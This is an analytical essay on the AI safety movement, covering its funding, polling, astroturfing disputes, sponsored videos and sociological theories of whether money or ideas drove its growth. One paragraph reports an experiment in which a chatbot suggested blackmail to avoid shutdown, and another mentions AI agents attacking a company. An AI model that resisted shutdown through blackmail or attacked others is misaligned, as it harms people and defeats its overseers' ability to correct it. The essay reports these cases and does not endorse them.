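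The letter's strength as expert advice is that its signatories work inside the companies building the most advanced systems, where they can see how fast the models are improving and how well the safeguards work. That knowledge helps less in deciding how much economic benefit society should give up for more safety, or how to verify that a rival country has slowed down. A thousand signatures don't make an argument sounder, though they show that more than a few eccentrics are worried.

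The endorsements are the best evidence for lobbying. A company that slows down alone falls behind its rivals, so it might well prefer a slowdown that binds all of them, and its engineers are more believable advocates for one than its executives. However, the companies haven't generally encouraged staff to talk about the danger. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, says that mostly former employees give interviews about existential risk, because current ones face cultural pressure and sometimes lack permission, especially at Anthropic. A company using extinction as a marketing theme would have no reason to keep its engineers quiet.

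That silence also makes signing an endorsed letter less impressive, because staff could sign without defying their employer. Robert O'Callahan took a bigger step by resigning from Google because his team was designing chips to make AI faster and cheaper. On these facts, the letter looks more like expert advice approved by the signatories' employers than a protest. Evidence that the companies helped draft it would strengthen the case for calling it lobbying. If the signatories refused to work on a model because their employer had ignored the letter, that would be a protest.

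### Opinion without mobilisation

Opinion polls suggest that AI safety has far more sympathisers than marchers. In polling by David Shor that Zvi reproduced in autumn 2026, 64 per cent of American voters thought it very or somewhat likely that AI "could pose a threat to humanity's survival", and 80 per cent thought the same of widespread job losses from AI within five to ten years. Another national poll found that nearly eight in ten Americans favoured slowing or stopping AI development.

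The wording matters, particularly for the survival question, which combines whether something is likely with whether it "could" happen. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 2 per cent might reasonably say yes. The job question is about what AI will do, so agreeing is a stronger claim. "Slowing or stopping" also groups people who want a little more caution with people who want to shut the laboratories.

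But when the Seismic Foundation asked the public to rank its concerns about AI, existential risk came last, below job losses and the effect on relationships, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*. Seismic's staff are marketing professionals who now work on AI safety, so they had no reason to want that answer. The result is compatible with Shor's, because people can think a disaster is possible and still worry more about their jobs.

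Shor ranked AI as a whole 22nd out of 39 issues in importance to voters, roughly level with crime. Politicians talk about crime constantly, so that rank is better than it sounds. He also found that AI's importance to voters had risen as much in one week as in the whole previous year. A rise that fast in response to news could reverse just as quickly.

These preferences alone would satisfy McCarthy and Zald's definition of a social movement. Tilly's definition requires public action, and almost none of the sympathisers have taken any. Their opinions still have political value, because a legislator who supports AI regulation now knows that most voters will approve, although few of them are likely to vote against a colleague who blocks it.

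### Whose victory are the data-centre votes?

Voters sided against data centres in 40 of 41 local measures on the subject. No AI safety campaign has a record like that, but these votes don't necessarily show a mass movement for AI safety.

A ballot records what people chose but not why. One person might vote against a data centre because of its demand for water and electricity, the noise, the loss of farmland or dislike for the company behind it, while another might hope to slow the race to superintelligence. An investigator could separate these motives by surveying voters or reading the campaign leaflets. They could also ask voters how they would feel if the company moved the project to the next county. The move would probably satisfy a local opponent, but it would do nothing for someone who feared extinction.

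Measures like these usually reach the ballot where residents have already organised, so 40 wins out of 41 may be weak evidence of opinion in places that never held a vote.

Some AI safety advocates are wary of these potential allies. Minh Nguyen, a former climate activist who now works in AI safety, told Transformer that in a broad alliance, passionate people with a poor grasp of the issue would overwhelm everyone else, giving arguments over data centres' water use as an example. PauseAI's leaders also want to keep their distance from general anti-AI feeling.

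The votes are therefore better evidence of local opposition than of an AI safety movement. A campaign to limit data centres could still slow AI development, whatever its members believe, and opponents could come to see themselves as part of one cause. The October walkout, with signs about water outside OpenAI's office, is an early example of how that might happen.

### Build American AI's supporters

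The industry's supporters are mainly names on a mailing list. Build American AI, a non-profit funded by the super PAC Leading the Future, describes more than 500,000 people as "grassroots" advocates. Transformer's *How to buy an AI ‘grassroots’ movement* found that the group appeared to have recruited them mainly through advertising. By early March 2026, it had spent between $500,000 and $600,000 on Google and Meta advertisements, which received 10 to 12 million views. If nearly all the names came from those advertisements, each name cost a little over a dollar.

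Federal records show that Leading the Future had given Build American AI $500,000 by the end of 2025. Like Public First Action, Build American AI doesn't have to name any other donors. Its director, Nathan Leamer, called OpenAI a funder in a text message to a Transformer reporter, according to Obsolete. OpenAI denies funding the group.

The claim of spontaneous support is weaker still. The people on the list seem to be real, and plenty of them may want America to "beat China", as the advertisements put it. But some may have misunderstood what they were joining. One advertisement said that "Congress must act now", while the group's template letter asks legislators to "clear away unnecessary regulations". Neither Build American AI nor Leading the Future answered Transformer's questions about the campaign. Without evidence that its members would do more than join, the list closely resembles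 the membership cards that the National Smokers Alliance collected in bars.

Build American AI has also tried to buy influence through influencers. The journalist Taylor Lorenz, who was one of those approached, reported in WIRED that marketing agencies offered influencers deals such as $5,000 for a TikTok video presenting China's progress in AI as a threat. It is a clear case of astroturfing if a creator takes the money and doesn't name the sponsor, because viewers will think they are hearing the creator's honest opinion.

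Lorenz and Tyler Johnston, who works for the watchdog Midas Project, later connected Build American AI to two X accounts that seemed to be on opposite sides. One mocked people who worry about AI. According to Obsolete, the other, "John Doomer", posed as one of them and posted violent imagery. If the connection is sound, the group helped make its opponents look dangerous. This would be closer to faking an opponent than to the usual form of astroturfing, which fakes support for the sponsor.

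### ControlAI's sponsored videos

AI safety groups also pay creators. ControlAI, a British campaign group, sponsored an episode of the popular science channel SciShow that has had 1.8 million views. The Future of Life Institute has funded 30 projects to make AI safety content, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. The institute's application form mentions a budget of $100,000 a month. The Frame Fellowship supported experienced creators for eight weeks on condition that 60 per cent of their content during that time covered AI's impact on society.

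ControlAI's chief executive discusses the sponsorship openly, and the group doesn't present viewers as members. SciShow host Hank Green felt free to say he leaned towards thinking it "silly" to believe AI would kill everyone. A sponsored video is ordinary advertising as long as its audience knows who paid for it. The same rule has to apply to all 30 of the Future of Life Institute's projects, and to creators who leave the Frame Fellowship with new opinions and a new source of income. If any of them hide the sponsor, they deserve the same criticism as Build American AI's influencers.

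Honest sponsorship can also produce misleading videos. Drew Spartz, who runs an AI safety channel, made a film about an Anthropic experiment in which a chatbot suggested it might use blackmail to avoid being shut down. The film flopped until he replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", a detail from deep in the research paper. It then reached 10 million views. Viewers learned about a real experiment, but the title gave them a poor idea of its main result.

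### Who founded Humans First?

The most direct charge of astroturfing against AI safety is aimed at Humans First, which calls itself a non-partisan movement of everyday people. The Dossier's *Astroturf and EA Dollars* alleges that Oliver Zhang and Arunim Agarwal incorporated the group in California while working for the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit that has received more than $12 million from Coefficient Giving. It alleges that they set up a companion lobbying group two months later. According to The Dossier, the Humans First website doesn't mention either man, and almost all of the group's early Instagram followers were from organisations linked to effective altruism.

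The allegation is unverified. The Dossier is a partisan outlet that calls the group a "censorship vehicle", and its article doesn't reproduce the incorporation papers or include a reply from Humans First. The central claim should be easy to check, because California keeps public records of who forms a company there. Later tax filings should also list the group's officers, though they don't have to list its donors.

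If The Dossier describes the founders accurately and Humans First left them out deliberately, the group concealed something supporters would want to know. Its support could still be genuine. Joe Allen, whom The Dossier names as a co-founder, is a close associate of the broadcaster Steve Bannon, and The Dossier accepts that Bannon's scepticism about AI might be genuine. It complains that organisers "harvested" conservative views they hadn't created, but most campaigns try to recruit people who already agree with them. The Dossier offers no evidence that anyone's support was bought.

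### Should AI safety become a mass movement?

Some people in AI policy would prefer that AI safety had no popular movement. In September 2025, Anton Leicht, in *Don’t Build An AI Safety Movement*, urged donors and established organisations to stay well away from popular organising. He thinks useful AI policies change too quickly for a movement to follow. If campaigners had built one around a pause at the level of GPT-4, or around a fixed limit on computing power, their demand would be unworkable today. A few experts can quickly drop an outdated proposal, but supporters who have marched for it may feel betrayed if it is dropped.

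They would also find it hard to tell whether they were making progress, because nobody can observe a small fall in the risk of extinction. Road safety campaigners, by contrast, can count deaths and move from seat belts to speed limits as the evidence changes. Leicht expects a movement without such a measure to drift towards causes that excite more people, such as jobs, the environment or dislike of technology companies.

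The 2026 protests offer a little evidence on both points. Stop the AI Race changed its demand from promises by chief executives to a treaty between governments, and about as many people came in November as in March. But a group of 150 is much easier to steer than one of 150,000. The placards about water at the October walkout are the kind of drift Leicht had in mind.

He also fears that organising would discredit existing public support. In his account, the Senate rejected the proposed ban on state AI laws because the opposition seemed genuine. If AI safety donors had already been organising populist conservatives, supporters of the ban could have dismissed the angry phone calls by tracing them to those donors. The Dossier's attack on Humans First is almost exactly what he predicted.

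Radicals are another danger. Leicht accepts that radicals can help moderates, but only when the public can tell the two apart, which shared donors would make harder. In April 2026, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Police arrested a 20-year-old man who had reportedly posted 34 messages on PauseAI's Discord server over about two years. PauseAI condemned the attack, but industry figures, including OpenAI's Chris Lehane, blamed the rhetoric of "doomers".

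Leicht would prefer narrow groups that each speak for a particular constituency, such as workers or artists. His model is Encode, a youth advocacy group that worked on laws against child sexual abuse material. He adds that such groups would cause less guilt by association if outsiders couldn't identify them as mainly concerned with safety. That advice could easily backfire, because if AI safety donors secretly paid for an artists' group, reporters could expose them as quickly as they exposed Public First's payment to Latino Victory Fund.

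Those who want a broader base think politicians need a reason to act. PauseAI's leaders say that Saskia Bricmont, a member of the European Parliament, agreed with them when they met but asked for more public support. Alex McCoy, who works on left-wing alliances for Humans First, told Transformer that Congress would legislate on AI anyway and that organised constituencies would shape the result. Because voters rank extinction last, he would begin with jobs, surveillance, children and data centres. He considers these "symptoms" of a few unaccountable billionaires controlling the technology.

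McCoy's diagnosis appeals to people who distrust billionaires, but it differs from the worry about extinction, because a democratically controlled laboratory could also build a system that nobody knows how to control. A coalition that agreed only on the symptoms might win limits on surveillance and new data centres, then break up before it tried to address the danger of extinction. Leicht is right that this could happen, but he relies on voters who may have forgotten the issue by the next election, and he offers AI safety no broad organisation to remind them.

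Recent events suggest that politicians can pay attention without a mass movement. Zvi reports that after the Hugging Face attack and Coxon's resignation, Nate Soares, who heads MIRI, went to Washington to meet one member of Congress and ended up answering questions from about six. They wanted to know how much time was left and what they should do, though no march had pushed them to ask. An expert was more useful to them at that point, but a mass movement would matter more later, when the companies' lobbyists arrived and the members had to decide whether supporting a bill was worth the trouble.

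## How the label changes the answer to ideas versus money

Nate Soares could answer those members of Congress partly because MIRI had been working on the subject for 26 years. Donors had paid for that work. The politicians had a reason to ask because OpenAI's agents had just attacked another company. His trip to Washington therefore fits three explanations of AI safety's growth: that its arguments persuaded people, that rich donors paid for it, and that AI systems improved until the danger was hard to ignore.

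People who argue about whether ideas or money made AI safety grow often mean different things by growth. Staff numbers, research papers, public attention and new laws can rise at different times, and money affects some of them more directly than others. Organisations need money to hire staff, but a frightening chatbot can attract public attention without grant funding. The theories behind the labels also explain different kinds of growth, so money plays a different role in each.

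### What money does in each theory

If AI safety is a social movement, resource mobilisation theory implies that money triggers its growth. McCarthy and Zald (1973), in *The Trend of Social Movements in America*, noted that American conservatives had long blamed left-wing movements on outside agitators and outside funding. They rejected most of that analysis but thought it was partly right, because few American movement organisations matched the textbook picture of aggrieved people banding together. Foundations, churches and the government were paying professionals to do what members had once done. Applied to AI safety, the theory predicts that organisations will grow after money arrives, even if the public is no more worried than before. McCarthy and Zald wrote that scholars had to understand both the aggrieved group and the resources, and they never claimed that money was enough.

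In 1986, the sociologists J. Craig Jenkins and Craig Eckert tested the theory on the civil rights movement by combining newspaper reports of protests with funding data. They found that protest came first and outside money followed, according to *Organizational Issues* (2014), a set of University of Wisconsin lecture slides. Funding fell after 1973, once the disruption had died down. The Ford Foundation's giving fits this order, since the Rockefeller Archive Center dates an important cluster of Ford's grants to 1965–1970, at least nine years after the Montgomery bus boycott began.

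Jenkins and Eckert also found that patrons "channelled" the movement by favouring moderate, professional organisations such as the NAACP's legal defence fund. Walker describes two explanations for this in *Beyond Channeling and Professionalization*. Foundations may choose moderates deliberately, to protect the position of the elite they belong to, or they may demand budgets and reports that only an organisation with an office and an accountant can produce. The channelling had limits. Some donors gave to groups they knew were militant, apparently because they wanted to support them, and the money doesn't seem to have distracted activists from Black Power.

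Money can also arrive early enough to affect a movement's goals. In the 1920s the NAACP was campaigning against lynching and mob violence. *The Price of Civil Rights* argues that funders used their leverage to redirect it, which Francis, who wrote the paper, calls "movement capture". The funder, the Garland Fund, worked with the NAACP on the legal campaign that eventually led to *Brown v. Board of Education*. Legal History Blog's *Francis and Witt on the NAACP and the Garland Fund* (2020) introduces an exchange between Francis and the legal historian John Fabian Witt over whether this was capture or the movement's own strategy. The question is hard to settle, partly because James Weldon Johnson, who ran the NAACP, also sat on the fund's board.

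Money matters less if AI safety is a scientific/intellectual movement, because Frickel and Gross treat funding as one of several conditions for success. Their theory implies that a programme with only respected critics, or only grants, will usually stall. As Understanding Society points out, these conditions only make success more or less likely, so one counterexample can't refute the theory.

Peter Haas, who studied expert advisers, argued that officials turn to experts when they face a problem they don't understand. Donors can keep those experts employed until then, but officials' interest should jump when something alarming happens, whatever donors are doing that year. In G. William Domhoff's account of elite power, donors select which ideas reach officials. If he is right, proposals that donors dislike should rarely get far, and advocates who defy their donors should lose influence.

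### Ideas, institutions and grants in order

The ideas are much older than the money. In 1965, the mathematician I. J. Good described how a machine that could design better machines might set off an "intelligence explosion". MIRI was founded in 2000. Nick Bostrom's best-known thought experiment, about an AI that turns everything it can reach into paperclips, comes from a 2003 philosophy paper, according to Transformer.

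Campos and Schiff say that Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute in 2003, but it opened in 2005, as part of a new Oxford school that the technology writer James Martin paid for. The error matters because it suggests that the university accepted Bostrom's ideas before a donor came along. They also date his book *Superintelligence* to 2013, but it came out in 2014.

Several major donors became interested after reading the arguments. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, came across Yudkowsky's essays in 2009, arranged to meet him and became one of the field's most dependable funders. Elon Musk recommended *Superintelligence* on Twitter in August 2014 and gave the Future of Life Institute $10 million the following January. Both men encountered the arguments before they gave money, which is strong evidence that donors didn't invent the worry in order to fund it.

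Musk's gift did attract scientists. Nearly 300 teams applied to the institute's first grant programme, and 37 received money. Some applicants had probably wanted to do this work for years, but academics apply for most grants they are eligible for, so the applications don't show how many. The billion dollars that Musk, Peter Thiel, Sam Altman and others pledged to OpenAI that December is less relevant than it looks, because OpenAI later said it had received about $135 million in donations, which it spent mainly on building AI.

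Open Philanthropy began funding AI risk on a large scale in 2016. That year Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the standard textbook on AI, founded his safety centre at Berkeley with Open Philanthropy as its main early backer. Researchers including Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano also published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* that year, which Campos and Schiff credit with helping to bring the subject into mainstream academia. Respected critics and large grants arrived together, as Frickel and Gross would expect, so the dates can't show which mattered more.

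The fifteen years before 2015 are a more useful test, because MIRI had plenty of ideas but only a small group of private donors. It attracted devoted readers but remained tiny, which supports resource mobilisation theory's claim that organisations need resources to grow. It also fits Frickel and Gross's argument that intellectual movements are more likely to succeed with high-status support, since Yudkowsky had no degree and few established AI researchers took his side.

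AI progress complicates the comparison. A neural network called AlexNet won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin in 2012, and Google bought DeepMind in 2014. When Holden Karnofsky explained his change of mind in 2016, he put the chance of AI transforming society within 20 years at at least 10 per cent. Anyone who began funding the field after 2012 could have been responding to this progress as well as to Yudkowsky or Bostrom. Tallinn's conversion in 2009 is better evidence of persuasion because AI was much less impressive then.

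Jenkins and Eckert's sequence doesn't fit AI safety. Donors had been funding it for more than a decade before PauseAI held a protest in 2023, so they can't have been reacting to unrest.

### When a funder disappeared

If donors sustain AI safety, losing one should shrink it, but public attention to AI safety rose enormously in the year after Sam Bankman-Fried's Future Fund collapsed. The fund launched in February 2022 and had committed about $160 million, across several causes, by September. Its staff resigned on 10 November, and the FTX exchange filed for bankruptcy the next day. The following year's attention came with the open letter calling for a pause, Geoffrey Hinton's departure from Google and the statement on extinction that company heads signed.

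OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, 19 days after the bankruptcy. Hinton told the New York Times that he had once thought machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away or more, but no longer did. He was already famous and didn't need a grant to say this. The collapse and the release came so close together that a simple before-and-after comparison can't separate their effects. Even if the loss of money halved the attention there would otherwise have been, attention could still have risen sharply.

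AI safety also didn't lose all its money when FTX collapsed. The Center for AI Safety, which organised the extinction statement, had received $6.5 million from FTX, but Open Philanthropy gave it about $5 million in the month of the collapse. In 2021 the Future of Life Institute, which wrote the pause letter, had received coins that it valued at about $665 million from Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum. Anthropic kept the $500 million that FTX had invested in it, and the bankruptcy estate later sold the shares to other investors. So the collapse shows that AI safety could survive losing one rich backer while others remained, but not how it would have managed without any.

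Individual organisations did suffer, and some grantees lost money they had already budgeted for. Open Philanthropy paused most new commitments in this area while it decided how selective to become, and invited applications from groups that had lost FTX funding. Resource mobilisation theory predicts this sort of damage. Because it is a theory about organisations, a rise in newspaper coverage is only weak evidence against it.

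Pandemic prevention would make a better comparison, because it lost the same donor but got no boost from ChatGPT. Bankman-Fried had funded Guarding Against Pandemics, a lobbying group run by his brother Gabriel, among other work in the field. The group lost its backer in the same week and largely disappeared from view, and pandemic prevention had no boom in 2023. This suggests that AI safety recovered more because of ChatGPT than because effective altruist causes are resilient in general. It is only one case, though, and many voters and politicians were tired of hearing about pandemics by then.

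Events in 2022 and 2023 support Haas's view. AI safety had its most generous new donor for most of 2022, but senior politicians showed little interest. In 2023 that donor had gone, but the US Senate held hearings on AI and Britain organised an international summit. Officials wanted advice because ChatGPT had surprised them. However, many of the people they turned to were available because of earlier grants. CSET and Horizon, for example, were both founded before ChatGPT's release.

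Haas's account fits the events of 2025 less well. AI was improving faster than ever and donors were still giving, but the new Trump administration was far less interested in AI safety experts. At a summit in Paris that February, Vice President JD Vance said that hand-wringing about safety would not win the AI future. He was surely no more certain about the technology than his predecessors. Uncertainty may explain why officials seek advice, but not whose advice they take. The size of the experts' budgets doesn't seem to explain that either.

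### When donors and advocates disagree

Domhoff's theory is easiest to test when a donor wants one thing and the people he funded want another. Peter Thiel was once MIRI's lead donor. By 2025 he was lecturing on the Antichrist. According to the Washington Post, he described that figure as someone who wants to stop all science and named Yudkowsky as an example. MIRI had moved in the opposite direction, from trying to solve alignment to campaigning for a ban on superintelligence. It kept its position and survived, helped by about $20 million in cryptocurrency that Buterin and an anonymous donor gave in 2021.

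Musk's interests changed as well. He signed the pause letter in March 2023, the same month he incorporated his own AI company, xAI. The Future of Life Institute, which he had helped launch with his $10 million, later called for a ban on the superintelligence that xAI and its competitors were trying to build. In California, the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety co-sponsored SB 1047, the bill that Anthropic wanted to weaken. Open Philanthropy was funding the center with money from Dustin Moskovitz, who had invested in Anthropic.

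In all three cases the advocates went against a donor's business interests, so they don't simply repeat what their funders want to hear. But each could afford to oppose the donor. MIRI had found new donors before Thiel turned on it in public, and the Future of Life Institute had Buterin's coins. An organisation with one funder and three months of savings might have behaved differently, and a list like this leaves out organisations that quietly changed their position or never opened.

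The distribution of grants fits the channelling thesis better than the advocates' behaviour does. Open Philanthropy's grants to think tanks were far larger than PauseAI's entire budget. Walker cites Fabio Rojas's study of a comparable choice by the Ford Foundation, which moved its support from Black political organisations to university departments of Black Studies. Walker's second mechanism could explain much of this without any plot. A think tank can describe what it will do with $5 million, whereas a volunteer network has no obvious way to spend that much.

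One funder's preferences can also influence other funders. Walker expected corporate foundations in the health sector to pay more attention to what other foundations gave than to whether suitable advocacy groups existed. His figures supported this, although the availability of groups still mattered. This influence is unusually direct in AI safety because other donors ask Coefficient Giving where to put their money. Coefficient says the opportunities it recommends to them are typically two to five times as cost-effective as the last dollar of its own giving in the field. That may be good advice, but a group Coefficient thinks poorly of could lose more than one potential funder.

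The record on policy is mixed. Britain and the United States added tests of advanced models, which Coefficient's grantees favoured, to government programmes, but neither banned superintelligence. Donor selection could explain this, but moderate proposals are also easier for officials to accept. A rich organisation backed the pause letter, but no pause followed. Ideas from AI ethics reached governments without Coefficient's help. According to Campos and Schiff, the vast majority of government AI strategies include long passages on ethics. Domhoff could reply that AI ethics had its own patrons, including the Ford and MacArthur foundations. That is true, but foundations back nearly every policy idea in Washington. The theory can be tested only if its proponents state in advance which foundations count and which proposals those foundations will block.

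### Causes with money and causes without

Money doesn't always create a following. Americans Elect raised about $35 million before the 2012 US election to put a centrist presidential ticket on the ballot. It paid for staff, software and the signatures it needed in more than half the states, but ended its search for a candidate because none had attracted enough support online.

Donors have had more success at building institutions. Walker describes Tim Bartley's study of forest certification, which labels wood and paper products from well-managed forests. Foundations coordinated their grants to create the organisations that run these schemes. But the grants worked alongside protest, and timber sellers had more reason to accept a label when activists might otherwise picket their shops. AI safety's early donors also built a network of organisations almost from nothing, though they had no protesters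 to put pressure on companies.

Some causes have grown quickly with very little money. Greta Thunberg began her school strike alone outside the Swedish parliament in August 2018, and just over a year later millions of people joined a week of climate demonstrations. Opponents of American data centres have won nearly all their local votes without AI safety's large donors. Both causes started with advantages that MIRI's founders lacked. Climate campaigners had spent decades building organisations and public concern, and a planned data centre gives its neighbours something specific to oppose.

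Comparing total budgets is less informative than it seems. Coefficient Giving estimates that philanthropists spent $9 billion to $15 billion on climate change in 2023, about 20 times what they spent on AI safety in 2024. That would put AI safety spending at roughly $450 million to $750 million. Coefficient uses the comparison to argue that AI safety needs more donors, so it has a reason to stress the gap. The figures also compare an old cause with a young one, and $100 million probably changes more in a field with 20 organisations than in one with thousands.

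It is also not unusual for a few recipients or donors to dominate. Jenkins, Carmichael and colleagues found in *Foundation Funding of the Environmental Movement* that the top 20 recipients got more than half of all foundation grants to American environmental groups, and that a third of those 20 had been leading recipients for over five decades. Few people would conclude that environmentalism is only a lobby, but it has millions of members whom the foundations don't pay, and AI safety has nothing similar.

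### Why nobody can divide the credit

Money and ideas could both have been necessary for AI safety to grow. Growth in paid staff requires money almost by definition. It is almost as certain that ideas were necessary, because Tallinn and Musk had no reason to fund AI safety until somebody had explained the danger to them.

Growth can't be divided into, say, 70 per cent money and 30 per cent ideas when most of it depends on both. Suppose a field would have no jobs with neither ideas nor money, 10 jobs with ideas alone, 5 with money alone and 100 with both. It would lose 90 jobs without the money and 95 without the ideas. Those losses add up to 185 jobs, more than the field has, because the jobs that depend on both are counted twice.

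Adding the causes one at a time doesn't help, because the result depends on the order. If the ideas come first, they account for 10 jobs and the money for the other 90. If the money comes first, it accounts for 5 and the ideas for 95. Economists sometimes average the two orders to get the Shapley value, which here gives ideas 52.5 jobs and money 47.5. That could be a fair way to share a bonus between two partners, but it is meaningless as history because it comes from a rule about fairness and doesn't describe anything that happened.

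The real case is harder because the causes also produced one another. Arguments persuaded donors, whose grants paid people to write more arguments. Sometimes the same person worked on both the ideas and the funding. Luke Muehlhauser was running MIRI when he interviewed Frickel about how intellectual movements succeed, and he later ran Open Philanthropy's grants on AI governance. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* mentions both the founding ideas and "large infusions of capital", and describes community-building and research as reinforcing each other.

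Even progress in AI wasn't fully independent. According to Campos and Schiff, Yudkowsky introduced DeepMind's founders to Thiel, who became the company's first investor. Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI a grant. Altman wrote in 2023 that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone else to accelerate the arrival of human-level AI. If he was even partly right, the warnings about AI helped produce the technology that later led people to take them seriously.

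Smaller questions can be answered, such as how much one funder's money mattered. Campos and Schiff describe an argument over whether the OpenAI grant sped up AI. The grant's defenders say that OpenAI would have raised the money elsewhere, so the grant changed little apart from giving Open Philanthropy some influence over the company's approach to safety. The same reasoning applies to AI safety organisations. In 2016 a group that Open Philanthropy turned down had few other funders to approach, whereas by 2024 it could try several foundations, a government institute or an AI company. Open Philanthropy's money was therefore probably hardest to replace between 2016 and 2022. A researcher with Open Philanthropy's records could check this by comparing applicants who narrowly won a grant with those who narrowly missed one, and counting how many of those who missed out found another funder or closed.

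| Theory | Job of money | Prediction for AI safety | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resource mobilisation (McCarthy and Zald) | Triggers growth in organisations | Organisations grow after donors arrive and shrink when donors leave | Mostly fits. MIRI stayed small for 15 years, and the field expanded after 2015. Other donors softened the loss of FTX |
| Patronage and channelling (Jenkins and Eckert) | Follows protest and favours professional groups | Protest comes before large grants, and moderates get most of the money | Half fits. Grants came long before protest, but think tanks received far more than PauseAI |
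| Scientific/intellectual movement (Frickel and Gross) | One of several conditions, alongside respected critics | Growth stalls when either critics or grants are missing | Fits, but critics and large grants arrived at about the same time |
| Epistemic community (Haas) | Keeps experts available until officials want them | Officials seek advice after a shock, whatever donors are doing | Fits 2023 well and 2025 badly |
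| Elite power (Domhoff) | Selects which ideas reach officials | Proposals that donors dislike fail, and defiant advocates lose influence | Mixed. Testing programmes succeeded and a ban did not, but MIRI and others defied donors and survived |
| Progress in AI | None | Attention rises after striking new systems, even among people with no grants | Fits public attention after ChatGPT, but doesn't explain why trained experts and organisations already existed |
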